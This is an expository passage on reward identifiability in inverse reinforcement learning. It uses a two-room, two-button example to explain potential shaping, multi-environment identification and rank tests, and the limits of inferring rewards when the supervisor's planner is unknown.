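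The converse concerns reward changes that preserve optimal behaviour in every environment. An IRL learner usually observes just one environment, which it knows, and a perfect supervisor's behaviour there is consistent with more reward functions. Reducing the designer's bonus for walking from west to east from 5 to 1 still doesn't make it a combination of rescaling and shaping. But the smaller bonus doesn't make leaving the east room worthwhile, so always pressing E remains optimal. Someone who watches a perfect supervisor in this building therefore can't tell whether she gets such a bonus.

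Rewards can also depend on where an action leads. Suppose button E becomes unreliable and takes the supervisor east only half the time. One reward function gives her 2 when the button works and 0 when it fails, and another gives her 1 in either case. She chooses before she knows the outcome, and the average reward is the same, so she presses E equally often under both. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state, for changing the rewards of outcomes without changing their average. This includes assigning any reward to outcomes that can't occur, such as pressing a working E button and arriving in the west room. The ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Cao and colleagues point out that this form loses nothing in a fixed environment, because the average over outcomes can replace the separate rewards.

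Finally, behaviour contains no information about states that the supervisor can't reach. If neither button leads to the building's attic, the attic's reward can be anything. A softly optimal supervisor takes every action sometimes, so with unlimited data she visits every state she can reach, but a perfect supervisor may not. Suppose a perfect supervisor starts in the east room and always presses E, getting a reward of 1 each time, for a total of 2. She would behave the same way if the west room gave 100 per step, or 200 in total for starting there, as long as pressing W in the east room gave less than −98. The learner never sees her in the west room, so it can't rule this out.

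### One reward function for every value function

For a softly optimal supervisor, the feasible set has an exact description. It follows from the softmax formula, which after taking logarithms becomes

$$\lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Splitting the action value into its immediate and future parts and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

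The learner has the supervisor's policy, the entropy weight, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, but not her value function $V$. With $V$, it could calculate her reward for every state and action.

So far this shows only that every reward function in the feasible set has this form, with its own value function in place of $V$. Cao and colleagues prove the converse in their first theorem. For any choice of numbers $v(s)$, one for each state, the formula gives the only reward function that has $v$ as its value function and the observed policy as its softly optimal policy.

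The proof has to show that the chosen numbers really are the value function of the reward function they produce. Let $V^*$ be the true value function for that reward, and let $g(s) = (V^*(s) - v(s))/\lambda$ be the scaled difference between the two. Putting the reward into the equation for the softly optimal value, $V^*(s) = \lambda \ln \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\lambda}$, and simplifying leaves

$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\Bigl(\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,g(s')\Bigr)$$

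At the state where $g$ is largest, the right-hand side is an average of terms no larger than $e^{\gamma \max g}$, so $\max g \le \gamma \max g$. Because $\gamma < 1$, it follows that $\max g \le 0$. The same argument at the state where $g$ is smallest shows that $\min g \ge 0$. So $g$ is zero everywhere and $V^*$ equals $v$. The softmax formula then gives the observed policy.

If the learner puts two different value functions into the formula, the resulting rewards differ by potential shaping, where the potential is the difference between the value functions. Kang states that two reward functions of state and action have the same softly optimal policy if and only if shaping turns one into the other.

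Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. In each state the learner observes $k$ probabilities, but they add up to 1, so only $k-1$ of them are independent. The learner therefore has $n(k-1)$ observations for $nk$ unknowns, which leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state, however many actions there are. For example, a supervisor with two rooms and ten buttons in each would supply 18 observations for 20 unknowns.

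These results do not require a finite number of states. Belomestny and colleagues prove that the same description of the feasible set holds for continuous state spaces, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend identifiability results to problems where actions can also be continuous.

If the learner sets $v$ to zero everywhere, the formula gives the log-probability reward. Any other constant value function gives the same reward plus a constant. With such a reward, the state the supervisor moves to never affects her choice, so she has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues call this supervisor myopic and argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume one.

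### All the rewards that fit the two rooms

The two-room example has four unknowns and two observations, so $v(\text{west})$ and $v(\text{east})$ can be chosen freely. Setting both to 3.22 in the formula gives reward A. For example, the reward for pressing E in the west room is then ln 0.8 + 3.22 − 0.5 × 3.22 ≈ 1.39. Keeping $v(\text{west})$ at 3.22 and raising $v(\text{east})$ to 5.99 gives reward B, and the reward for the same press becomes ln 0.8 + 3.22 − 0.5 × 5.99 ≈ 0.

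One of the two free numbers only adds a constant to the reward, and the other sets how the supervisor's preference for E is split between reward for being in the east room and reward for pressing the button. If each step in the east room gives a reward of $x$, then each press of E must give $1.39 - x/2$. Up to an added constant, the feasible set contains exactly these rewards, one for every value of $x$.

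| Each step in the east room pays | Each press of E pays | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| −2.77 | 2.77 | dislikes the east room but goes there to press E |
| 0 | 1.39 | cares only about the button (reward A) |
| 1.39 | 0.69 | likes both |
| 2.77 | 0 | cares only about the room (reward B) |
| 5.55 | −1.39 | dislikes pressing E but puts up with it to be in the east room |

Unlimited observation therefore doesn't even settle whether she likes the east room. On the first row she would pay to avoid it.

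The learner does find out that the payoff of the button plus half the payoff of the room comes to 1.39, and that the payoff of the button is the same in both rooms. Each button leads to the same place from either room, so if she liked pressing E more in one room, she would press it more often there. If she had pressed E 80% of the time in the west room and 60% in the east room, the learner could conclude that E pays 0.98 more in the west room.

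### Why graded mistakes are informative

Skalse and colleagues work out the ambiguity for perfect and imperfect supervisors in the same framework. Their Theorem 3.2 concerns a perfect supervisor who takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Her policy determines the reward function only up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations. A reward function $R_2$ belongs to this family if there is some function $\Psi$ of the state for which

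$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\bigr] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. $\Psi$ serves as the new value function. The left-hand side is the value of taking action $a$ under the new reward, and the condition requires the old optimal actions to reach the new optimum and all others to fall short of it. They may fall short by any amount, and the amount can differ from one state to the next.

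Their Theorem 3.3 covers two imperfect supervisors, the softly optimal one and one they call Boltzmann-rational, who applies the softmax to the action values of a perfect supervisor, as in the Bayesian method. For both, the policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which leaves a much smaller family of possible reward functions.

The two-room example shows how much smaller the set of possible reward functions becomes when the supervisor is imperfect. Suppose again that she gets one reward for the east room and another for pressing E. If she is perfect and always presses E, the learner can conclude only that the reward for pressing E plus half the reward for the room is at least zero. A reward of 0.01 for pressing E fits, and so does a reward of a million. If she is softly optimal and presses E 80% of the time, the same sum must equal 1.39.

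A softly optimal supervisor makes large mistakes less often than small ones. If she presses W 45% of the time, E is better by only 0.20, but if she presses it 5% of the time, E is better by 2.94.

This works only if the frequency of her mistakes depends on how much reward they lose, and the learner knows how. If her finger instead slipped on 20% of presses regardless of the rewards, the learner would see the same 80:20 split but could infer only that she prefers E, as with a perfect supervisor. Her mistakes also have to be common enough to appear in the record. At a gap of 10 between the buttons, a softly optimal supervisor presses W about once in 22,000 presses, so a learner with a few hundred observations probably couldn't distinguish her from a perfect supervisor.

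A similar effect appears when the supervisor compares recorded sequences of events instead of demonstrating. Skalse and colleagues assume that she usually picks the sequence with the higher total reward, and does so more reliably as the difference grows. The learner can tell rewards A and B apart from some of these comparisons. If she compares pressing E once in the west room with pressing W once there, and both sequences end after the press, she picks E 80% of the time under reward A and 50% of the time under reward B, because the reward for being in the east room falls outside the sequence. With comparisons between fragments of every length, including an empty one, the learner can determine the reward of every possible transition, even the constant. If it can compare only endless sequences that all start in the west room, it again cannot distinguish A from B, because the shaping that connects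 them changes none of the totals. The learner can infer less from comparisons without mistakes than from noisy ones, because they show only which sequence is better. These results assume that the learner asks about each pair many times and knows the exact form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues warn that with many other kinds of noise it could not infer the size of the differences.

### The economists' version and their remedy

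Economists found the same ambiguity in models of dynamic discrete choice. Rust stated in 1994 that these models are in general not identified, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, determined the extent of the problem. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses among several alternatives, and the economist wants to separate the regular payoff of each from the person's momentary preferences.

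The data determine the regular payoffs only after the economist fixes the probability distribution of the whims, the discount factor, and the present and future payoffs of one reference alternative. Magnac and Thesmar prove that for each choice of these three, exactly one set of payoffs for the other alternatives fits the data, so two economists who choose differently will each find payoffs that fit perfectly. Like the value function in the theorem of Cao and colleagues, the payoffs of the reference alternative can be chosen freely, with one number per state. Magnac and Thesmar also allow for whims that persist, as when someone is in the mood for W all week, and this leaves even more undetermined.

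The discount factor is on the list because an observer can't tell from choices alone whether a person looks ahead. Manski had already proved that for any model of a forward-looking person, some model of a person who ignores the future predicts the same choices. In the two rooms, a supervisor with reward A and a discount factor of 0 also presses E 80% of the time. The theorem of Cao and colleagues assumes the discount factor is known, so the feasible set is larger for a learner that has to guess it.

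If we know the discount factor and the distribution of the whims, we can identify the difference in value between two plans without fixing the reference payoffs. In the first plan, the person chooses some alternative now, the reference alternative next time, and whatever is best after that. In the second, she chooses the reference alternative both times and then whatever is best. In the two-room example, with W as the reference, the plans are E then W and W then W, and both end in the west room. The first plan is worth 1.39 more under both rewards, because of pressing E under reward A and because of the step she spends in the east room under reward B. We can therefore infer the total value of the detour from her behaviour, but not which part of it she values.

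The usual remedy is to set the payoff of the reference alternative by convention, typically to zero in every state. Kang calls it the anchor action and shows how the rest follows. For an anchor action $a_0$ with zero payoff and an entropy weight of 1, the formula for the reward becomes an equation for the value function alone:

$$V(s) = -\ln \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_0)\,V(s')$$

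This equation has exactly one solution. Once the learner has the value function, it can calculate all the other rewards. In the two rooms, with W as the anchor, pressing W always leads west, so $V(\text{west}) = 1.61 + 0.5\,V(\text{west})$, which gives $V(\text{west}) = 3.22$. For the east room, $V(\text{east}) = 1.61 + 0.5 \times 3.22$, which is also 3.22. These values produce reward A. Taking E as the anchor instead gives a reward of −1.39 for pressing W, which is reward A minus a constant.

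The anchor doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can represent, which is why Kang describes it as a normalisation and not a restriction. But it does determine which reward function the learner infers from that behaviour. Setting the payoff of W to zero in both rooms assumes that a press of W is worth the same to her in either room, and so that being in the east room is worth nothing in itself. To arrive at reward B, the learner would have had to set W's payoff to 2.77 in the east room and 0 in the west room, and her behaviour gives it no reason to do so.

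The assumption is easier to defend if the anchor's payoff is known from elsewhere. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and Kang notes that its payoff, the cost of a new engine, is part of the model's specification. Pressing W has no such known payoff. The previous section's shortcut of assuming that the reward depends only on the room is also a convention, and it leads to reward B. A learner will infer that the supervisor likes the button if it uses the anchor, or that she likes the east room if it uses the shortcut, and both conclusions will fit her record perfectly.

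## When the ambiguity matters and which observations remove it

The learner can't tell whether the supervisor values the button or the room, but this only matters for some uses of the reward function. If the learner only has to take over pressing the buttons in the same building, rewards A and B both lead it to press E all the time, and the supervisor loses nothing if it has picked the wrong one. If the owner plans to demolish the east room and wants to know whether the supervisor would miss it, the two rewards give different answers.

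Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. The data are again a function $f$ of the reward function, and the learner's question is another function, $g$. The question might be which policy is best in some building, or how often the supervisor will press E next year. The ambiguity is harmless for this question if, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

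If reward functions that produce the same data also give the same answer to a question, the learner can answer it using any reward function in the feasible set. Skalse and colleagues say that such a question tolerates the ambiguity of the data.

### Acting where the supervisor acted

The usual question is which policy is best in the environment where the supervisor acted, and the ambiguity almost never affects the answer. If she is softly optimal, the rewards in the feasible set differ only by potential shaping and by how they spread an action's reward over its outcomes, and neither changes which policy is best. If she is perfect, the feasible set is much larger, but her actions in the states she visits are optimal under every reward in it. A learner that starts where she did needs to know the best actions only in those states.

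The main exception is a supervisor who compares recorded sequences and never makes a mistake. Suppose she prefers ending up in the east room to the west room, and prefers either to being stuck in the lift. A learner that knows only this ranking can't tell whether she would leave the west room by pressing a button that takes her to the east room half the time and leaves her stuck in the lift otherwise. It could tell if she also compared such gambles.

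A learner can also misread a perfect supervisor who has two equally good buttons and happens to use only one. It will infer that the other button is worse if it assumes she uses every optimal action. Skalse and colleagues consider this a mild mistake when the aim is to act well, since no bad action becomes optimal under the inferred reward. They also point out that reinforcement learning programs often fail to find the best policy, and that it may then be safer to know how the supervisor ranks all policies. Rewards that agree on the best policy can rank the others differently, so the second-best policy under the inferred reward could be terrible under hers.

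### The rewired rooms

If the electrician crosses the wires, so that E leads west and W leads east, and the supervisor knows, she still presses E 80% of the time under reward A. Under reward B she presses W 80% of the time and E 20%, because W now leads to the room she likes. A learner that takes over in the west room and acts on the wrong reward always presses the wrong button. Either mistake lowers her discounted reward by 2.77.

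This is consistent with the earlier result that potential shaping, which turns B into A, preserves the best policy in every environment, because shaping attaches its bonus to the next state. Applied to reward B, it gives the supervisor 1.39 for arriving in the east room. In the old building she arrives there exactly when she presses E, so the bonus can also be treated as a reward for pressing E, which is reward A. After the rewiring, pressing E and arriving in the east room are different events. A supervisor who gets 1.39 for arriving in the east room now prefers W, as under reward B, while reward A still favours E. Changing the discount factor separates the two rewards in a similar way, because shaping cancels out over time only for the discount factor in its formula.

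Transfer is harder still if the reward can depend on where an action leads. Let $P_1$ be the transition probabilities in the environment where the learner observed the supervisor, and $P_2$ those in the environment where it will use the reward. Choose any number $L(s,a)$ for each state and action. Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that some reward function $R_2$ is indistinguishable from the true one in the first environment and satisfies

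$$\sum_{s'} P_2(s' \mid s,a)\, R_2(s,a,s') = L(s,a)$$

for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the environments. Crossing the wires changes all of them. In the old building, pressing E never led to the west room, so any reward for that outcome fits, and in the new building every press of E has it. The learner could infer a reward that makes any behaviour there look best.

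For each state and action, the proof needs the average of $R_2$ to equal the true average under the old probabilities and $L$ under the new ones. Some choice of $R_2$ always satisfies both conditions if the two probability distributions differ. Suppose button E used to work 90% of the time and now works 89%, and its average reward used to be 1. A reward of −989 when it works and 8,911 when it fails averages 1 under the old probabilities but 100 under the new ones.

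Few people would take such a reward seriously, and the theorem matters much less if the learner rules it out. If all rewards lie between −10 and 10, the same change in the button can't shift the average by more than 0.2. As Skalse and colleagues note, the theorem also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the present state and the action, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left. Suppose each button in the two rooms starts to fail one time in ten and takes her to the other room instead. She would still press E 80% of the time under reward A, and 75% of the time under reward B, a modest difference compared with the one from crossed wires. But leaving the next state out of the reward is an assumption, and a supervisor may care where a press takes her.

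### Observing the supervisor in a second environment

If the learner can also observe her in the rewired building, it can identify the true reward. Up to an added constant, the rewards that fit her behavior in the old building give $x$ for each step in the east room and $1.39 - x/2$ for each press of E. In the rewired building, W leads to the east room, so E's advantage over W becomes $1.39 - x/2 - x/2 = 1.39 - x$. If she presses E 20% of the time there, this advantage is −1.39, so $x$ is 2.77 and reward B is correct.

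A different discount factor also removes the ambiguity. With the old wiring, if she multiplies the next step's reward by 0.9 instead of 0.5, E's advantage is $1.39 - x/2 + 0.9x = 1.39 + 0.4x$. The table shows how often she then presses E under each reward that fits the original record.

| Each step in the east room pays | Each press of E pays | Old wiring, discount factor 0.5 | Crossed wires, discount factor 0.5 | Old wiring, discount factor 0.9 |
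|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.77 | 2.77 | 80% | 98% | 57% |
| 0 (reward A) | 1.39 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1.39 | 0.69 | 80% | 50% | 87% |
| 2.77 (reward B) | 0 | 80% | 20% | 92% |
| 5.55 | −1.39 | 80% | 2% | 97% |

Nobody can set a supervisor's discount factor directly, but a risk that everything will end has the same effect as lowering it. If her discount factor is 0.9 and the building closes for good after each step with probability 4/9, she behaves as if her discount factor were 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. A learner could therefore observe her under both discount factors, before and after she finds out that the building will stay open.

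Cao and colleagues' second theorem states when two environments are enough. Let $\pi$, $P$, $\gamma$ and $v$ be the supervisor's policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and her value function in the first environment, and mark those in the second with a tilde. Their first theorem gives her reward in terms of her policy and value function, so if she has the same reward in both environments,

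$$\lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') = \lambda \ln \tilde\pi(a \mid s) + \tilde v(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde v(s')$$

for every state and action. The learner knows everything here except the two value functions. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, it has $nk$ linear equations for $2n$ unknowns.

Two solutions of these equations can differ only by functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ for which

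$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

Each side of the equation is a change of reward that doesn't affect behaviour, the left side in the first environment and the right side in the second. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if this equation holds only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. In that case, the only change of reward that doesn't affect behaviour in either environment is adding a constant. The learner can then determine one value function, and from it the reward, up to a constant.

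The equations may also have no solution, which lets the learner check its assumptions. Her record in the old building implies that the reward for E exceeds the reward for W by the same amount in both rooms. If her reward function is unchanged, she must press E equally often in both rooms of the rewired building. If she instead presses it 80% of the time in one room and 30% in the other, no single reward function fits both records.

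The check doesn't catch every error. Suppose the learner observes one person in the old building and another in the rewired one. If the first likes button E and the second likes the east room, the first presses E 80% of the time and the second presses it 20% of the time. The learner will conclude that both have reward B, and nothing in either record shows that this is wrong for the first person. The learner also errs if it observes a supervisor with reward B who hasn't noticed the rewiring. She still presses E 80% of the time, so the learner infers reward A.

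### A test for pairs of environments

Checking the value-distinguishing condition directly is awkward, because it concerns all possible functions $w$ and $\tilde w$. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent condition that a computer can check. Let $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ be the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments. The learner can determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

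$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

The matrix has a column for each of the $2n$ unknown values. Its rank is the number of independent constraints the equations place on those values, and it is at most $2n-1$ because the equations cannot determine the added constant. For the old and rewired rooms, the matrix has four columns and rank 3, so the pair meets the condition. Observing the supervisor twice in the same building gives only rank 2, however long the learner watches. The condition extends to three or more environments.

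Rolland and colleagues tested the rank condition on simulated supervisors. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, the highest possible. They also used a grid of 100 cells in which a move sometimes doesn't go in the intended direction. There, the reward could be recovered up to a constant from supervisors acting under two levels of this noise, or from two supervisors with different discount factors under the same noise. All these supervisors were softly optimal by construction, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show how well the method would work on people.

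Some parts of a reward remain hidden no matter how many environments the learner observes the supervisor in. Suppose it sometimes rains on the building, and no button affects the rain. Adding any amount to the supervisor's reward for rainy steps changes none of her choices, so the learner can't tell whether she hates rain or loves it. Rolland and colleagues prove in general that the learner can't identify the reward if some part of the state changes independently of everything else, including her actions. Economic models are full of such variables, such as demand, the weather and the stock market.

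### Deadlines

A single building can serve as several environments if the supervisor has a deadline. Suppose she starts in the west room, makes two button presses, and goes home, with no reward for where she ends up. Under reward A she presses E 80% of the time on both presses. Under reward B she presses E 80% of the time on the first press but only half the time on the second, because she leaves before she could enjoy the east room and so has no reason to prefer either button.

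Cao and colleagues credit Kim and colleagues (2021) with a result of this kind for environments without chance, and extend it to those with chance. The reward must not change over time, and the learner must know what the supervisor gets for her final state. The supervisor must also be able to reach every state after the same number of steps, and her possible action sequences must differ enough in how long they keep her in each state. In an environment without chance, it is enough that she can stay in her starting state and reach every other state within $d$ steps, provided the deadline is at least $d+1$ steps away. In the two rooms $d$ is 1, so two presses are enough. The learner must observe many such short runs, because each contains only one final press.

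### Why similar environments help little

An exact policy in each of two environments can determine the reward even if the environments are almost the same. If the policies are estimated, similar environments can leave a large error in the reward. If the learner observes 10,000 presses in the old building and 10,000 in the rewired one, its standard error in $x$, the payoff of the east room, is about 0.04. If the two environments are instead the old building with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the error is about 0.1. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51, E's advantage changes by only $0.01x$, so the learner has to multiply its estimate of the change by 100 to recover $x$, which also multiplies the error by 100. The standard error of $x$ is then about 3.5, which is more than the difference between rewards A and B.

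For larger problems, Cao and colleagues recommend checking the singular values of the equations, which measure how strongly the equations respond to changes in the unknowns in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the added constant. The second smallest should not be much smaller than the largest. For the three pairs above, the second smallest value is 1, 0.33 and 0.009.

Errors in the transition probabilities cause a further difficulty, because even a tiny one can raise the rank of the matrix and make a useless pair of environments appear to pass. Rolland and colleagues give a safe threshold. If each estimated transition table is within $\epsilon$ of the true one (in spectral norm, a measure of the size of a matrix), and $\sigma$ is the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, the true matrix has the required rank whenever

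$$\sigma > \epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$$

If the estimated matrices have the singular values just given, the old and rewired buildings allow an error of up to 1 in each table, while the discount factors 0.5 and 0.51 allow an error of less than 0.01. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so the second pair needs more than ten thousand times as many observations as the first.

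### Choosing the environments

These results take the environments as given. If the learner can choose where to observe the supervisor, it can look for environments in which the rewards that still fit its observations lead to different behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, which Amin and Singh consider superficial, is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every environment, for example because one is twice the other. Experimental ambiguity arises because the learner has observed the supervisor in too few environments, and the learner can remove it by choosing more.

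If the supervisor is perfect and her reward depends only on the state, a learner that can observe her in any environment it chooses can find her reward for $d$ states to within $\epsilon$, apart from representational ambiguity. The number of environments it needs grows only like $\ln(d/\epsilon)$.

A simple case shows how so few environments can be enough. Suppose the learner already knows which of several rooms the supervisor likes best and which she likes least, and sets their rewards to 1 and 0. In every other room, it gives her one button for staying there and another for a gamble, which permanently moves her to the best room with probability $q$ and to the worst room otherwise. A perfect supervisor stays if her room's reward is above $q$ and gambles if it is below. The learner starts with $q = 0.5$ and halves the range of possible rewards with each new environment, so after ten environments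 it knows each reward to within a thousandth. It can set a different $q$ in each room, so it can test them all at once.

Few real learners can redesign the environment like this. Amin and Singh also give a method for a learner that must choose from a limited set of environments. It always picks the one expected to shrink the set of possible rewards the most. They show that these choices are nearly the best possible, and in a simple maze the method did much better than methods that observe a single environment. Both of Amin and Singh's methods require the supervisor to act well in environments that may be new to her. If she needs time to learn a new environment, the learner may mistake her early errors for preferences.

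Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to a series of tasks, which the learner may or may not be able to choose. If it can't choose, it may never get a task that distinguishes between two rewards, so the aim is to act well on new tasks. They also note that the original cooperative version of IRL keeps both parties in a single environment, so the ambiguity remains, and they suggest combining it with several tasks. Learners that change the supervisor's situation by acting beside her are a separate case, discussed later.

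### Assuming that only the state matters

A learner that can observe only one environment can still reach a single answer by restricting the rewards it considers. A common restriction, mentioned earlier, is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-room example, a learner that assumes this infers reward B even if the supervisor has reward A, so it wrongly expects her to switch to W after the rewiring.

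The learner can sometimes tell from the record that the assumption is wrong. If she pressed E more often in one room than in the other, no reward for the rooms alone could explain her behaviour. Cao and colleagues give the general condition for such a reward to exist and suggest that, when none does, the learner could look for the reward that depends least on the action. But reward B predicts exactly the 80:20 split seen in both rooms, so here the learner cannot tell from the record whether the assumption is wrong.

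Even if the assumption is true, the environment has to let the learner compare the states. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the supervisor could go to either from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. In a deterministic environment, the learner can identify a reward for states if and only if all the states are linked. Suppose a building has two floors and every press takes the supervisor to the other floor, so that she chooses only the room. Adding $c$ to the reward of every ground-floor room and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from that of every upstairs room doesn't affect her choices, so the learner can rank the rooms on each floor but can't compare one floor with the other.

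Fu and colleagues built the assumption into a method called adversarial IRL, which was meant to separate a transferable reward from the potential. As Kang describes it, one program generates behaviour while another, the discriminator, tries to tell the supervisor's steps from the generated ones. The discriminator gives each step from $s$ to $s'$ the score

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

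where $g$ is meant to become the reward and $h$ the potential. It puts the probability that the step came from the supervisor at $e^f/(e^f + \pi(a \mid s))$, where $\pi$ is the generating program's current policy. That program then adjusts its policy to earn higher scores, plus an entropy bonus, and the two programs take turns until neither can improve.

In the ideal case, the generated behaviour matches the supervisor's exactly, and the discriminator gives every step a probability of one half. This requires $e^f$ to equal $\pi(a \mid s)$, so the score $f$ is the log-probability of the supervisor's action. Kang points out that a learner could find this just by counting how often she takes each action. Any further information about the reward comes from the form of the score.

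The score must be −0.22 for pressing E and −1.61 for pressing W in both rooms. The two scores in a room differ only in $\gamma h(s')$, so $h$ must be 2.77 higher for the east room than for the west. Pressing E gets the same score in both rooms, so $g$ must also be 2.77 higher for the east room, which makes $g$ reward B. If $g$ could depend on the action, it could equal the log-probability reward with $h$ at zero everywhere, and reward A would fit again.

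Kang proves that $g$ matches the true reward up to a constant under four conditions: the true reward depends only on the state, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, the states are linked and the supervisor can enter each of them, and training reaches its optimum. Uncertain outcomes are a problem because the score depends on the state that a step reaches, while the log-probability of the action doesn't. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024) dealt with this mismatch by replacing $h(s')$ with its average under a learned model of the environment. Kang notes that even then, the actions' outcomes have to vary enough to rule out every other potential.

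Cao and colleagues also criticise the original argument for not stating clearly what choices the supervisor needs. If the two rooms had a single button that took her to either room at random, the rooms would be linked, but she would have no choices and the learner could learn nothing about her reward.

### Predictions that hold without knowing the reward

A learner that can't identify the reward may still be able to predict what the supervisor will do in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for this, again in terms of ranks. After the learner has observed her in two environments, every reward that fits both gives her policy in a third if and only if observing her there would add no information about the reward. For example, if the environment has an action that leaves everything as it is, observing her under two discount factors is enough to predict her behaviour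 under any other.

Rolland and colleagues demonstrated the general result on a grid of 100 cells, where wind from one of four directions pushes the traveller one cell further at each step. The traveller can't affect the wind, so the learner can't identify the reward, however many supervisors it observes. But after observing four supervisors, each under a different pattern of winds, the learner could find the best policy for any other pattern. Rolland and colleagues suspect that this number is related to the number of wind directions.

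Their second example is a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. They observed the firm under two levels of randomness. The matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, yet the learner could predict the firm's behaviour at a third level, 15 times the higher of the first two. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the learner could also recover the weights exactly. The assumption was correct because they had built the model that way.

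Economists have likewise found that some counterfactual predictions are the same for every payoff function that fits the data. Suppose the owner of the two rooms starts giving the supervisor a bonus of 1 unit of reward each time she presses W. E's advantage falls from 1.39 to 0.39 whether she likes the button or the room, so she will press E about 60% of the time. The learner can predict this because the bonus adds the same known amounts to every reward in the feasible set, so these rewards still differ only by shaping. If the owner instead makes the east room twice as rewarding, the prediction depends on how rewarding the room was before. She will press E 94% of the time if she has reward B and 80% if she has reward A.

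This distinction also applies to taxes. Rolland and colleagues write that assessing the effect of a tax on financial transactions requires knowing investors' preferences for trading. If the tax is a fixed charge per trade, the learner needs to know how much the money is worth to investors in units of reward, but it doesn't have to choose between the rewards that fit their behaviour. But if the tax also changes how prices move, it changes the transition probabilities, and those rewards may then lead to different predictions.

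## Inferring rewards when the supervisor makes systematic mistakes

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the supervisor's planner, the rule that turns her reward function into behaviour, and that her mistakes are random. But people also make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that allows only for random errors can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. A learner that thinks she overvalues immediate pleasure might infer that she enjoys writing through the night.

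If the learner doesn't know the planner, it has to infer both the planner and the reward function from the supervisor's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to identify both, even if the learner prefers simple explanations.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

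Armstrong and Mindermann write the planner as a function $p$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner-reward pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They assume that the learner knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so it can predict everything the supervisor will do. They consider only deterministic policies, so suppose for now that she always presses E.

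Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R)=\pi$. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. A supervisor with this planner always presses E, even if she hates both the button and the east room, as someone might from habit or compulsion.

A learner that acts for her can therefore lose her a lot of reward. Its regret is the value of the best policy for her reward function minus the value of the policy it follows:

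$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s) = V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s)$$

If every reward function with values between −1 and 1 is possible, then whatever policy $\pi$ the learner follows,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)(s)$$

The bound holds because $-R$ is possible whenever $R$ is. A policy's regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ add up to the difference in value between the best and worst policies for $R$, so at least one of the two regrets is half that difference or more. In the two rooms, the largest possible regret when starting in the west room is 4. A learner that always presses the same button could have a regret of 4. One that tosses a coin to choose each press has a regret of at most 2.5, and no policy can guarantee a regret below 2.

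Everitt and colleagues had published this bound in 2017 for a learner that sees a corrupted version of its reward. In reviews published by NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, a referee objected that applying the bound to planners added little and thought the important part was the argument about simplicity.

### Why more environments need not help

When the planner was known, a second building was enough to identify the reward function. If the supervisor always pressed E in the old building and always presses W in the rewired one, she likes the east room. But if the planner is unknown, she may dislike the east room and always choose the button that is worst for her. That explanation also predicts her behaviour in both buildings, and in any other the learner might try.

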